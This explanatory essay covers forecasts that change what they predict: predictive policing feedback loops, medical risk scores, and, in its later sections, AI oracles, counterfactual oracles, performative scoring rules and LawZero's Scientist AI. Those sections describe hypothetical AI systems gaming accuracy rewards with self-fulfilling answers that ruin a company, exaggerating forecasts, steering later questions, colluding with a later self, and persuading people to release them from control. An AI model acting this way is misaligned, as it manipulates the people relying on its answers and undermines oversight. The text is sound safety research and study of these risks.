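Schools know which students graduated, so the Wisconsin researchers could check the dropout scores against a nearly complete record. Nobody has such a record for crime, so a police department can check a forecast of drug offenses only against the offenses that somebody noticed and wrote down. The offense and its record are separate variables, and a forecast can affect the record without affecting the offense.

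In place-based crime prediction, software forecasts where crime will occur and the police send patrols there. Officers notice more offenses in places they patrol, so a forecast can increase a district's recorded crime even if no more crime takes place.

### Four targets in one graph

A forecast of "crime" in a district could refer to the offenses people commit, the offenses residents report, the incidents patrols discover, or the arrests. One graph contains all four:

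forecast → patrols → discovered incidents → arrests
true crime → discovered incidents
true crime → residents' reports → arrests
patrols → true crime
patrols → residents' reports

| Target | Path from the forecast | Effect of a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| True crime | Patrols may deter offenders | Lower or unchanged |
| Residents' reports | Patrols may change true crime and people's willingness to report it | Either direction |
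| Discovered incidents | Patrols notice more offenses but may also deter some | Usually higher |
| Arrests | Through discovered incidents and residents' reports | Either direction |

If patrols deter nobody, the causal graph has no arrow from patrols to true crime. True crime is then isolated from the forecast, but discovered incidents and arrests are still reflexive.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. The estimates apply national patterns to Oakland's population, so they could miss local differences, but probably not a difference as large as 200-fold.

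Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest sellers of such software at the time, to the Oakland records. In this algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The algorithm mostly selected areas that the police records already over-represented. In a further simulation, the researchers added 20 percent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the added incidents into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between those areas and the rest of the city grew. The simulation assumed the 20 percent increase, so it shows how forecasts would change if patrols found more crime but doesn't test whether they do.

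In its defense, PredPol said that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Records of drug crime depend much more on where officers look than records of car theft do, because the owner of a stolen car usually calls the police and a person who buys drugs does not.

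### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. An officer visits one of two districts, A or B, each day. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, colored by district. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same color.

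Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, and the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to either. The urn starts with one ball for each district. Days without a discovery leave it unchanged, so only the discoveries matter:

1. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. Suppose it is in A. The urn now has two balls for A and one for B.
2. The next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. If it is, the urn has three balls for A and one for B.
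3. The next discovery is in A with probability 3/4.

The chance that the first three discoveries are all in the same district is

2 × ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ½.

If the officer had chosen a district by tossing a coin each day, it would have been ¼.

In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If it settles at 80 percent, the officer goes to A on 80 percent of days and makes 80 percent of all discoveries there. The forecast then matches the record, although only half of the crime is in A. Any other share would have matched just as well. The outcome sensitivity is 1 for A's share of discovered incidents and 0 for its share of true crime.

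A longer history makes the result less random, but the police still never learn that the two districts have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will probably settle within 10 percentage points of 60 percent.

If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually goes to only one district. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. When half the balls are B's, B receives about 52 percent of the new ones. This raises B's share, which sends the officer there more often. B's share of new balls is always higher than its current share, so its share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

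However, this may take an extremely long time. If the urn starts with the same large number of balls for each district and never loses any, the record has to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B's share reaches 90 percent. The process is faster if the crime rates differ more or if old incidents drop out of the record, as they do in PredPol's algorithm.

Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of removal per round. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which started with 609 and 379 balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

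Reports from residents reduce this error because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the first area's share settles at about 60 percent under the paper's formula, much closer to the correct 56.7 percent. This estimate assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes and that patrols do not affect their willingness to report.

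Crime reports can be misleading even when patrols don't affect them. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, the software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less crime, regardless of how much crime there was. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simulation included no patrols that could affect the data. The forecasts did not cause the bias, so isolating the reports from the forecasts would not have removed it.

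### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that requires no change to the forecasting software. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball has the other district's color. As patrols visit a district more often, a smaller share of their discoveries there enters the record.

Suppose 90 percent of the balls are A's, and the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to either district. Over 1,000 visits, with the urn's shares held fixed, the calculation is:

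| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Discovered incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Share of discoveries recorded | 10% | 90% |
| Recorded incidents | 9 | 9 |

The record now correctly shows equal crime rates, but the correction discards 82 of the 100 discoveries. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn approached the right share of patrols. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data the same way, its forecasts also fluctuated around the right share.

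The correction depends on officers discovering crimes in proportion to the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, each visit there produces more discoveries, and adjusting for the number of visits does not remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported incidents don't reflect actual crime.

### Evidence from police departments

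In Los Angeles, researchers randomly chose each day whether patrols received a map made by an algorithm or by a police analyst. Each map marked twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but no increase in total arrests across the police divisions. The racial and ethnic composition of those arrested also did not differ significantly.

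The algorithm chose places with more crime, so the doubling does not show that the forecasts caused arrests. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes, not arrests, so additional arrests could not directly affect its later forecasts. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a system that learns from incidents found by the patrols it directs.

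*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to testing the loop by comparing forecasts that police received with forecasts they did not. In November 2019, a large US police department added two types of burglary to the crimes it used for its PredPol forecasts, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar boxes when police did and did not receive them, while accounting for each box's location and recent crime.

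When police received a box, recorded serious property and violent crimes there fell by about 3 per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of about 9. Crime did not appear to move to neighboring boxes. But shots-fired calls rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly equal to their average. Officers may have heard more shots, or residents may have been more willing to call when police were nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker.

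The same forecasts therefore seem to have lowered some recorded numbers and raised others. Later forecasts for a patrolled place will be lower if patrols reduce burglaries and higher if they lead to more shots-fired calls. The department used both kinds of data to make its forecasts, so whether the loop raised or lowered them overall depended on how much each kind contributed.

Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, and changes in reporting could explain part of the fall in recorded crime. Deterrence may also be weaker elsewhere. In *Police Patrols and Crime*, Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni (2017) estimated, with little uncertainty, that a realistic increase in ordinary patrols had no effect on crime. The field evidence supports a path from forecasts to crime records, but neither the Los Angeles trial nor Jabri's study establishes that forecasts drift further from true crime over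 the years.

Older methods can have the same problem. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found feedback both in predictive policing and in hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with a lot of past crime. Over the 300 days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases both methods sent a disproportionate number of officers to White neighborhoods, so the direction of the bias depended on the city and its data.

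### More diagnoses without more disease

A medical risk score can also affect the record without affecting the event:

risk score → testing → diagnosis ← disease.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have an undetected disease whether their score is high or low, so the score contains no information about who is ill. Doctors test half of the patients with high scores and a tenth of the others, using a test that is always right. They diagnose the disease in 10 percent of patients with high scores and 2 percent of those with low scores. The diagnoses therefore make patients with high scores seem five times as likely to be ill.

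Real scores can be informative and still affect diagnoses. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, report a randomized trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. An AI system used recordings of the heart's electrical activity to identify patients whose hearts might be pumping poorly. For half of the patients, doctors received an alert if the risk was high. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5 percent of this group and 1.1 percent of the other. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in how many patients had the condition, and an alert does not cause it, so the alerts probably led doctors to diagnose more of the existing cases.

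About 17 percent of patients in each group had a heart scan. Among high-risk patients who had one, 34 percent received a new diagnosis with alerts and 20 percent without. The alerts therefore seem to have changed which patients received scans without changing how many did. Deaths within 30 days were about the same in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials of such systems, including this one, and found 36 percent more new diagnoses with AI.

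In other cases, diagnoses rise with testing. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nine Indianapolis clinics to usual care, a computer-generated dementia risk score, or the score plus a short patient questionnaire. The score alone increased neither testing nor diagnoses. With the questionnaire added, 37 percent of patients received diagnostic assessments and 15.4 percent received new dementia diagnoses, compared with 29 percent and 12.4 percent under usual care. A forecast of recorded dementia in these clinics would have to account for the screening method, even though screening could not have caused dementia.

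### Scores that change survival

When a score determines treatment, it can change the event itself:

risk score → treatment → survival.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

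With invented numbers and equally many patients of each type, survival might be:

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumors receive it | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |

The AUC measures discrimination, or how well the model separates survivors from patients who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, the model's AUC improves because using the model has halved survival among patients with a poor prognosis.

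A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20 percent survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new data, the model would correctly predict 20 percent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either has not changed anyone's treatment or has changed it without affecting survival.

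A successful model can also appear to get worse. If doctors give an effective treatment to high-risk patients, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by AUC might then withdraw it even though it was helping patients. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, the researchers recommend randomly choosing which doctors can use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

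Records alone may not show whether a forecast changed the event. Suppose doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient dies. The hospital's records will show a correct prediction whether or not treatment would have saved the patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about.

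### Checking the record that settles the forecast

A target is isolated only if the forecast has no causal path to the record that will be used to score the forecast. A forecaster has to check for paths through everything that produces the record: the event, the search for it, and the person or procedure that decides what to write down.

A forecast published this morning cannot affect how many burglaries took place last night, but it can affect how many of them the police have on record by the end of the week, because patrols may find a broken window or prompt a neighbor to call. This is the same distinction as the one between Coinbase's revenue and the figure its accountants later announced. The forecast can also affect the record without changing the number of patrols, if officers are more likely to classify an ambiguous break-in as a burglary when it is inside a forecast box.

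An independent measurement can help separate these effects. A city could survey a random sample of residents about crimes against them, in areas chosen without regard to the forecasts, with interviewers who don't know the forecasts asking the same questions everywhere. If sending patrols to randomly chosen boxes raised police-recorded burglaries there but left burglaries in the survey unchanged, the forecasts would probably be affecting only the record. If burglaries fell in both, deterrence would be the more likely explanation. For a risk score, a hospital could test a random sample of patients regardless of their scores, which would show how common the disease is among patients doctors would not otherwise have tested.

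## A question-answering AI scored only on unread answers

Crime forecasts can raise the recorded crime they predict, but PredPol's software did not choose its forecasts for that effect. An AI that learns whatever earns a high accuracy score might choose answers that make themselves true, because those answers would be accurate. This is a problem even for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads.

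### Two answers that make themselves true

Let x be the AI's prediction of some quantity and y the value that people later observe. Training minimizes the squared loss, (x − y)². Because people read x and react to it, y depends on x. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, calls a prediction self-confirming when it is a fixed point (y = x).

Suppose the question is what a company's shares will cost in a week. If the AI answers with less than $20, lenders desert the company, it fails, and the shares are worth $0. If the AI answers with $20 or more, the price averages 20 + 0.5x, with a variance of 25 (a typical deviation of $5). Two answers are then self-confirming: $40, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, and $0. The expected loss is the variance plus the squared difference between the answer and the average price:

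x = 40: 25 + 0² = 25
x = 0: 0 + 0² = 0.

An AI that takes its own influence into account therefore answers $0 and ruins a healthy company. It does this even if it has no aim of harming the company, because a worthless share is easier to predict than a valuable one.

An AI that only refits its answer to the latest price, as the bank did with its card forecasts, also ends at a self-confirming answer, but which one depends on its first answer. Its answers approach $40 if the first is $20 or more, and otherwise move to $0.

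### What the AI has a reason to control

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks one variable as a decision and one or more others as the reward. The share-price example has three arrows:

answer → share price → reward
answer → reward.

The diagram has a direct arrow from answer to reward because the score compares the answer with the price. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to determine which variables an AI might gain by controlling. The test is to give a variable X the value it would have under a different answer, while keeping everything that doesn't depend on X as it was under the AI's best answer. If this would change the expected reward, the AI has an incentive to control X.

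They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Otherwise, the AI either cannot affect X or gains no reward by affecting it. If the path exists, some mechanisms compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the real mechanisms do, or how strong the incentive is.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the path has to start at the decision. An earlier criterion required only a path from X to the reward. Under that criterion, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could cause this.

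The criterion requires more than a path from the forecast to the target, so a forecaster may have no reason to influence a reflexive target.

| Paths in the diagram | Is the price isolated from the answer? | Can the AI gain by controlling the price? |
|---|---|---|
| No path from answer to price | Yes | No |
| Answer → price, but no path from price to reward | No | No |
| Answer → price → reward | No | Possibly |

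A human analyst on a flat fee could be in the middle row. The flat fee removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but the analyst's forecast might still ruin the company by accident.

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may gain by making users more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. The posts still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

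### Erasing the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the counterfactual oracle, does the same for predictions:

1. Someone asks a question, and the AI gives an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability such as 1 percent.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the AI receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

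Suppose the share price averages $36, again with a variance of 25, when nobody reads an answer. The AI's expected reward is then

−0.01 × [25 + (x − 36)²],

which is highest at x = 36. Answering $0 no longer pays. It still ruins the company if people read it, but the AI earns nothing on those occasions. After an erasure the company survives, and an answer of $0 has an expected loss of 25 + 36² = 1,321.

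*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) has a separate diagram for each result of the random draw, and neither contains a complete path from the answer through the price to the reward. When people read the answer, it can affect the price, but the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. When nobody reads the answer, the price affects the reward, but there is no arrow from the answer to the price.

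A single diagram with the random draw as an extra variable would hide this. It would need both arrows, since each operates under one result of the draw, and the graphical criterion would wrongly leave open an incentive to control the price. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, avoid the difficulty with a twin network, which contains two copies of the outcome:

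answer → price after people read it
answer → reward ← price if nobody reads it.

The company's sales and other common causes affect both prices. The price people will actually pay is still reflexive, but it has no path to the reward. The price that determines the reward is isolated from the answer. The twin network describes what the AI should aim for, and the random erasures are a way to train it to aim for that.

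Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward. An AI that predicts the next item in a series of observations can instead base its prediction on a message that an erasure has occurred. The difference between this prediction and one made without the message is an estimate of how much the answer changes the outcome. In the share example, the two predictions might be $36 and $40, or $36 and $0.

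Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the AI to a short list of safe answers. This is meant to stop it from composing a message that persuades someone to release it from human control. The design leaves the causal path through the price intact, so if $0 is on the list, the AI still has a reason to choose it.

### The cost of answering for an unread world

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned

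0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after a prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A network that has learned the unread profits perfectly underestimates the profit after each published prediction by 30 percent of the unread figure, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network is trained only to predict profits when its predictions go unread, and it already does that correctly.

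Training is also slow. If the system erases 1 percent of answers, people have to ask 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored ones. Someone must also measure the outcome for each scored question, even though nobody saw the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, researchers would have to test the treatment even when the answer is erased.

People who lose an answer will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against doing so. If people ask a second AI and read its answer, the most accurate answer for the first AI is whatever the second one said, whether $40 or $0. Both self-confirming answers return, even though the first AI cannot affect the price that determines its score.

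Rubi and Johannes write in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the same can happen when two companies each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Erasing both answers on the same random draw would avoid this, but the companies would have to cooperate.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who has read the answer knows that this assumption is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. The chance is 40 percent if the AI gives no answer, but falls to about 31 percent if it publishes 40 percent.

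How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. The unread answer gives P(Y | do(F = nothing)), which is what Congress needed when it considered banning cotton forecasts. A health official who wants to know how an epidemic would develop if nobody acted needs a conditional forecast, because officials might act even without seeing a forecast. The founder wants to know her chances after everyone has read the answer. Heitzig keeps her question but has the AI report a set of values, so that the AI does not choose among the self-confirming ones.

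### Scoring answers that people read

Another approach is to score the AI on answers that people do read and look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point. They assume that the size of the outcome sensitivity is at most L.

The Brier score makes honesty optimal when forecasts have no influence, but even modest influence changes this. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.64 + 0.2 × F. The honest forecast is 0.80, with an expected squared error of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the AI publishes 0.90 instead, the chance rises to 0.82, and the expected squared error is

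0.82 × 0.1² + 0.18 × 0.9² = 0.154.

The AI gains by exaggerating because exaggeration makes the event more certain. Other scoring rules do not solve the problem. Chan (2022) proves in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that, under this kind of influence, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast optimal unless that forecast is 0, 0.5 or 1. This remains true if the forecaster also risks a fine that grows with the size of the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random, the optimal forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

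They also limit how wrong the optimal forecast can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the optimal forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most L times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is exactly the difference between the forecast of 0.90 and the resulting probability of 0.82. If L is below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is also limited. Here the limit is 0.08 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.1, which is again the exact distance.

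With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules that make the importance of accuracy proportional to e^(KF), where F is the forecast and K is some number. When the chance responds linearly, as in the example, the error is the outcome sensitivity divided by K. Reducing the error to one percentage point requires K = 20, which makes accuracy about 28 times as important near a probability of two-thirds as near one half. Reducing it to a tenth of a point requires K = 200, which makes accuracy about 300 trillion times as important. An AI trained under such a rule might hardly learn to predict events with a chance near one half. The researchers prove that every rule with equally small errors has a similar imbalance.

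With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Whatever the scoring rule, some pattern of influence within the limit L leads to an error above a certain minimum, which for small L is at least proportional to L. An AI forecasting a three-candidate race could therefore have some reason to misreport under any scoring rule, although the possible error shrinks as its influence does.

In simulations with five outcomes, random linear influence and a score equivalent to the Brier score, the distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 over 948 runs. The distance between the optimal forecast and the fixed point averaged 0.15. Errors can therefore be substantial when forecasts have a lot of influence, but the simulations don't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

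A nearly honest AI may still favor one fixed point over another. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run is self-confirming at 10, 60 and 90 percent. An exponential scoring rule favors either the lowest or the highest of these forecasts, depending on which outcome it makes more important. Repeated retraining can also lead to fixed points, but it does not favor the ones that score better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between several predictors as another remedy.

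### Predictors that ignore their own effects

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses what to predict without regard to any effect of its prediction. They consider a counterfactual oracle safer only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

Training on historical data does not guarantee that an AI will honestly report its estimates. Past share prices could not have responded to answers the AI gave years later, so an honest AI would earn the same training scores as one that looks for the answer with the lowest loss, taking into account the answer's own influence on the price. The two might differ only once people start reading their answers, when the honest AI says $40 and the other says $0.

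Everitt, Kumar and colleagues assume that a system trained on independent outcomes will continue to act as if its answers had no effect. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to hope so, since reporting an estimate is simpler than calculating how to exploit it, but they know of no training method that makes this consequence-blindness more likely.

Erasing answers leaves another path open if the AI cares about its score on later questions:

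read answer → what people do → later questions → later rewards.

The AI gets no reward for an answer people read, but that answer can influence what they ask next. An AI that values future rewards could distort its answers to get easier questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design therefore requires the AI to disregard later questions, which Rubi and Johannes say current methods cannot guarantee. A consequence-blind oracle would also ignore how its answers affect later questions.

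### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes a use for an AI that cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. Such an AI has little reason to forecast a distant election accurately, but it may try to impress whoever grades the answer now. The proposal replaces one distant forecast with a chain of shorter ones:

1. On August 7, the AI predicts what it will say on September 7.
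2. On September 7, it predicts what it will say on October 7. Comparing this with the August answer gives the August reward.
3. On October 7, it forecasts the election. Comparing this with the September answer gives the September reward.
4. On November 7, the election result gives the October reward.

Only the October forecast has the election as its direct target. Arun argues that the whole chain should still track the result. If the AI could foresee a mistake in its next forecast, it would have a reason to avoid that mistake when making the forecast. A bias that affects every step could build up along the chain, but training would penalize it at each comparison.

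Choosing the next forecast as the target creates the path

August forecast → September forecast → August reward.

The first arrow can run through voters and campaigns that react to the August forecast, so the AI may gain from making a self-fulfilling one. It can also run directly, if the AI sees its August forecast when it answers in September. This direct route exists even when the final target is practically isolated. An August forecast of November rainfall would not noticeably affect the rain, but it could still affect the AI's September answer. Developers could close the direct route by hiding the August forecast from the AI, but this would not close the route through people who read it.

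The October forecast also helps determine the September reward, because it is the target of the September forecast. Suppose the AI said 50 percent in September, and news then raises a candidate's chance to 90 percent. With squared differences as losses, the AI's options in October include:

| October forecast | September loss | Expected October loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
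| 70% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An AI that cares only about its October reward correctly answers 90 percent, but one that cares about the whole chain answers 70 percent, because underreacting to the news makes its September forecast look better. Arun mentions the risk that an AI might cooperate with its later self in this way but is unsure how serious the risk is. In this example, the AI's October forecast stays honest only if it gives no weight to the September reward.

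## Scientist AI: isolating the training signal instead of the target

A counterfactual oracle learns to predict a world in which nobody reads its answers, so it can be wrong about the world in which people do. LawZero, a research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system whose answers people are supposed to read and act on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. The core of the system is a Predictor that takes a statement, such as "it rains in Montreal on January 1, 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Many of its targets will be reflexive. The design leaves the path from the Predictor's published answers to those targets in place, but removes the path from the answers back to its own training.

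### The missing arrow

Most chatbots have this path. Developers train them partly on how people rate their answers, so a model can learn to give answers that please. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger for forecasts with a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup, who can make an accurate prediction by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. This only pays if someone rewards the footballer for accuracy after the match. In the Predictor's case, the graph is

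deployed answer → later world ↛ dataset → updated model.

The crossed arrow must be missing. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a causal model requires that the answers of a Predictor trained on n records not directly or indirectly cause any of those records. In practice, developers fix the dataset before training, and nothing that happens after deployment enters it.

A fixed dataset is not enough, because developers could still simulate the effects of an answer and reward the Predictor for effects they like, or save several versions of the model and keep the one whose forecasts did best after release. The design therefore also forbids scoring, updating or choosing between versions based on the real, predicted or desired effects of publishing an answer. This rule is the informal version of consequence-invariant training.

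### Questions about published answers

The Predictor still has to know what its answers would do. During training, it therefore gets questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)),

which ask how likely y is, given x, if somebody sets the published answer to q. In Heitzig's start-up example, where investors as well as the founder read the answer, the correct responses are:

| Published chance of success | Resulting chance of success |
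|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

The question already specifies the published answer, so the Predictor cannot improve its score by picking an answer that is easy to make true. The AI that ruined a healthy company by forecasting a share price of $0 could do so because it chose the forecast and was then rewarded for the outcome.

The do-notation also stops the Predictor from treating its own answer as evidence. Suppose it normally publishes 90 percent only for companies with excellent sales. If it observed that it had published 90 percent, it could infer that sales were excellent and raise its forecast merely because its earlier forecast was high.

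The right-hand column of the table is difficult to learn because the founder receives only one answer, so the records never show what would have happened after the others. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events are already at work in past ones. Whether lessons from artificial situations would carry over to real investors is an empirical question.

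### The formal condition

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is a broad set of starting beliefs and Dₙ the dataset. The formal version of consequence-invariance considers every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all probabilities under P₀. Let σ be one such rearrangement, σy the event that y becomes, and σQ the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged one. Consequence-invariance then means, for every σ:

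- for a Predictor, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx);
- for a training objective, J(Q) = J(σQ);
- for a training process, the chance that a training step turns Q into Q′ equals the chance that it turns σQ into σQ′.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each day. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. A Predictor could steer the counter to +5 by publishing 75 percent whenever the counter is to the left of +5 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right. No test of accuracy would reveal the steering, because every forecast between 25 and 75 percent is correct once published.

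Let σ swap left and right. If the starting beliefs are symmetric between the two directions, an invariant Predictor must give a move right from +3 the same probability as a move left from −3. The steering Predictor gives 75 percent to a move right from +3 but only 25 percent to a move left from −3, so it violates the condition.

A Predictor that steers the counter back to 0 still satisfies the condition, because it behaves the same on both sides. The condition only prevents the Predictor from favoring one future over another when the two are symmetric under the starting beliefs. It does not restrict how the Predictor treats futures that no allowed rearrangement can exchange.

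An objective that gives a bonus whenever the counter reaches +5 also violates the condition, because swapping left and right changes which Predictors get the bonus. An objective that only measures distance from Pₙ can satisfy the condition if it weights mirrored questions equally. Pₙ is always invariant, since σ changes neither the dataset nor the probabilities under P₀.

The design requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not every Predictor that training produces. A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to certify from a system's answers, and that its exact relationship to the informal ban on consequence-dependent signals still needs work.

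### Several correct answers

In the Predictor's notation, a fixed point is an answer q for which

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)).

For the founder, 10, 80 and 90 percent all satisfy this equation, and the Predictor does not choose among them. LawZero leaves that choice to the Scaffold, separate code that must follow explicit rules people can audit. The Scaffold may, for example, prefer the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the answer closest to being one. Under a written rule to avoid business failures, the Scaffold would publish 90 percent and the start-up would probably succeed, so the choice of forecast would still steer the outcome.

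Heitzig proposes removing the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. The obvious requirement is that publishing the set should lead to a probability inside it. But the set containing only 10 percent and the set containing only 90 percent both meet this requirement, so the AI would still have to choose. Heitzig therefore asks for more. Readers may narrow a published set down and act on any part of it, so a set C must satisfy

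C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if readers act on the part C′. The empty part stands for no answer, which gives 40 percent. The set containing only 10 percent now fails because it leaves out 40. Heitzig proves that a smallest set satisfying the equation always exists, and would have the AI report that one.

The set for the start-up begins with 40 percent, the chance if the AI gives no answer. Publishing 40 percent changes the chance to 31 percent, so 31 also belongs in the set. Repeating this step gives 23, 17, 14 and eventually values very close to 10. Readers can also act on several of these numbers at once, which adds more values. The smallest set contains everything from 10 to about 26 percent and scattered values up to 40. If the AI has to report an unbroken interval, the answer is 10 to 40 percent.

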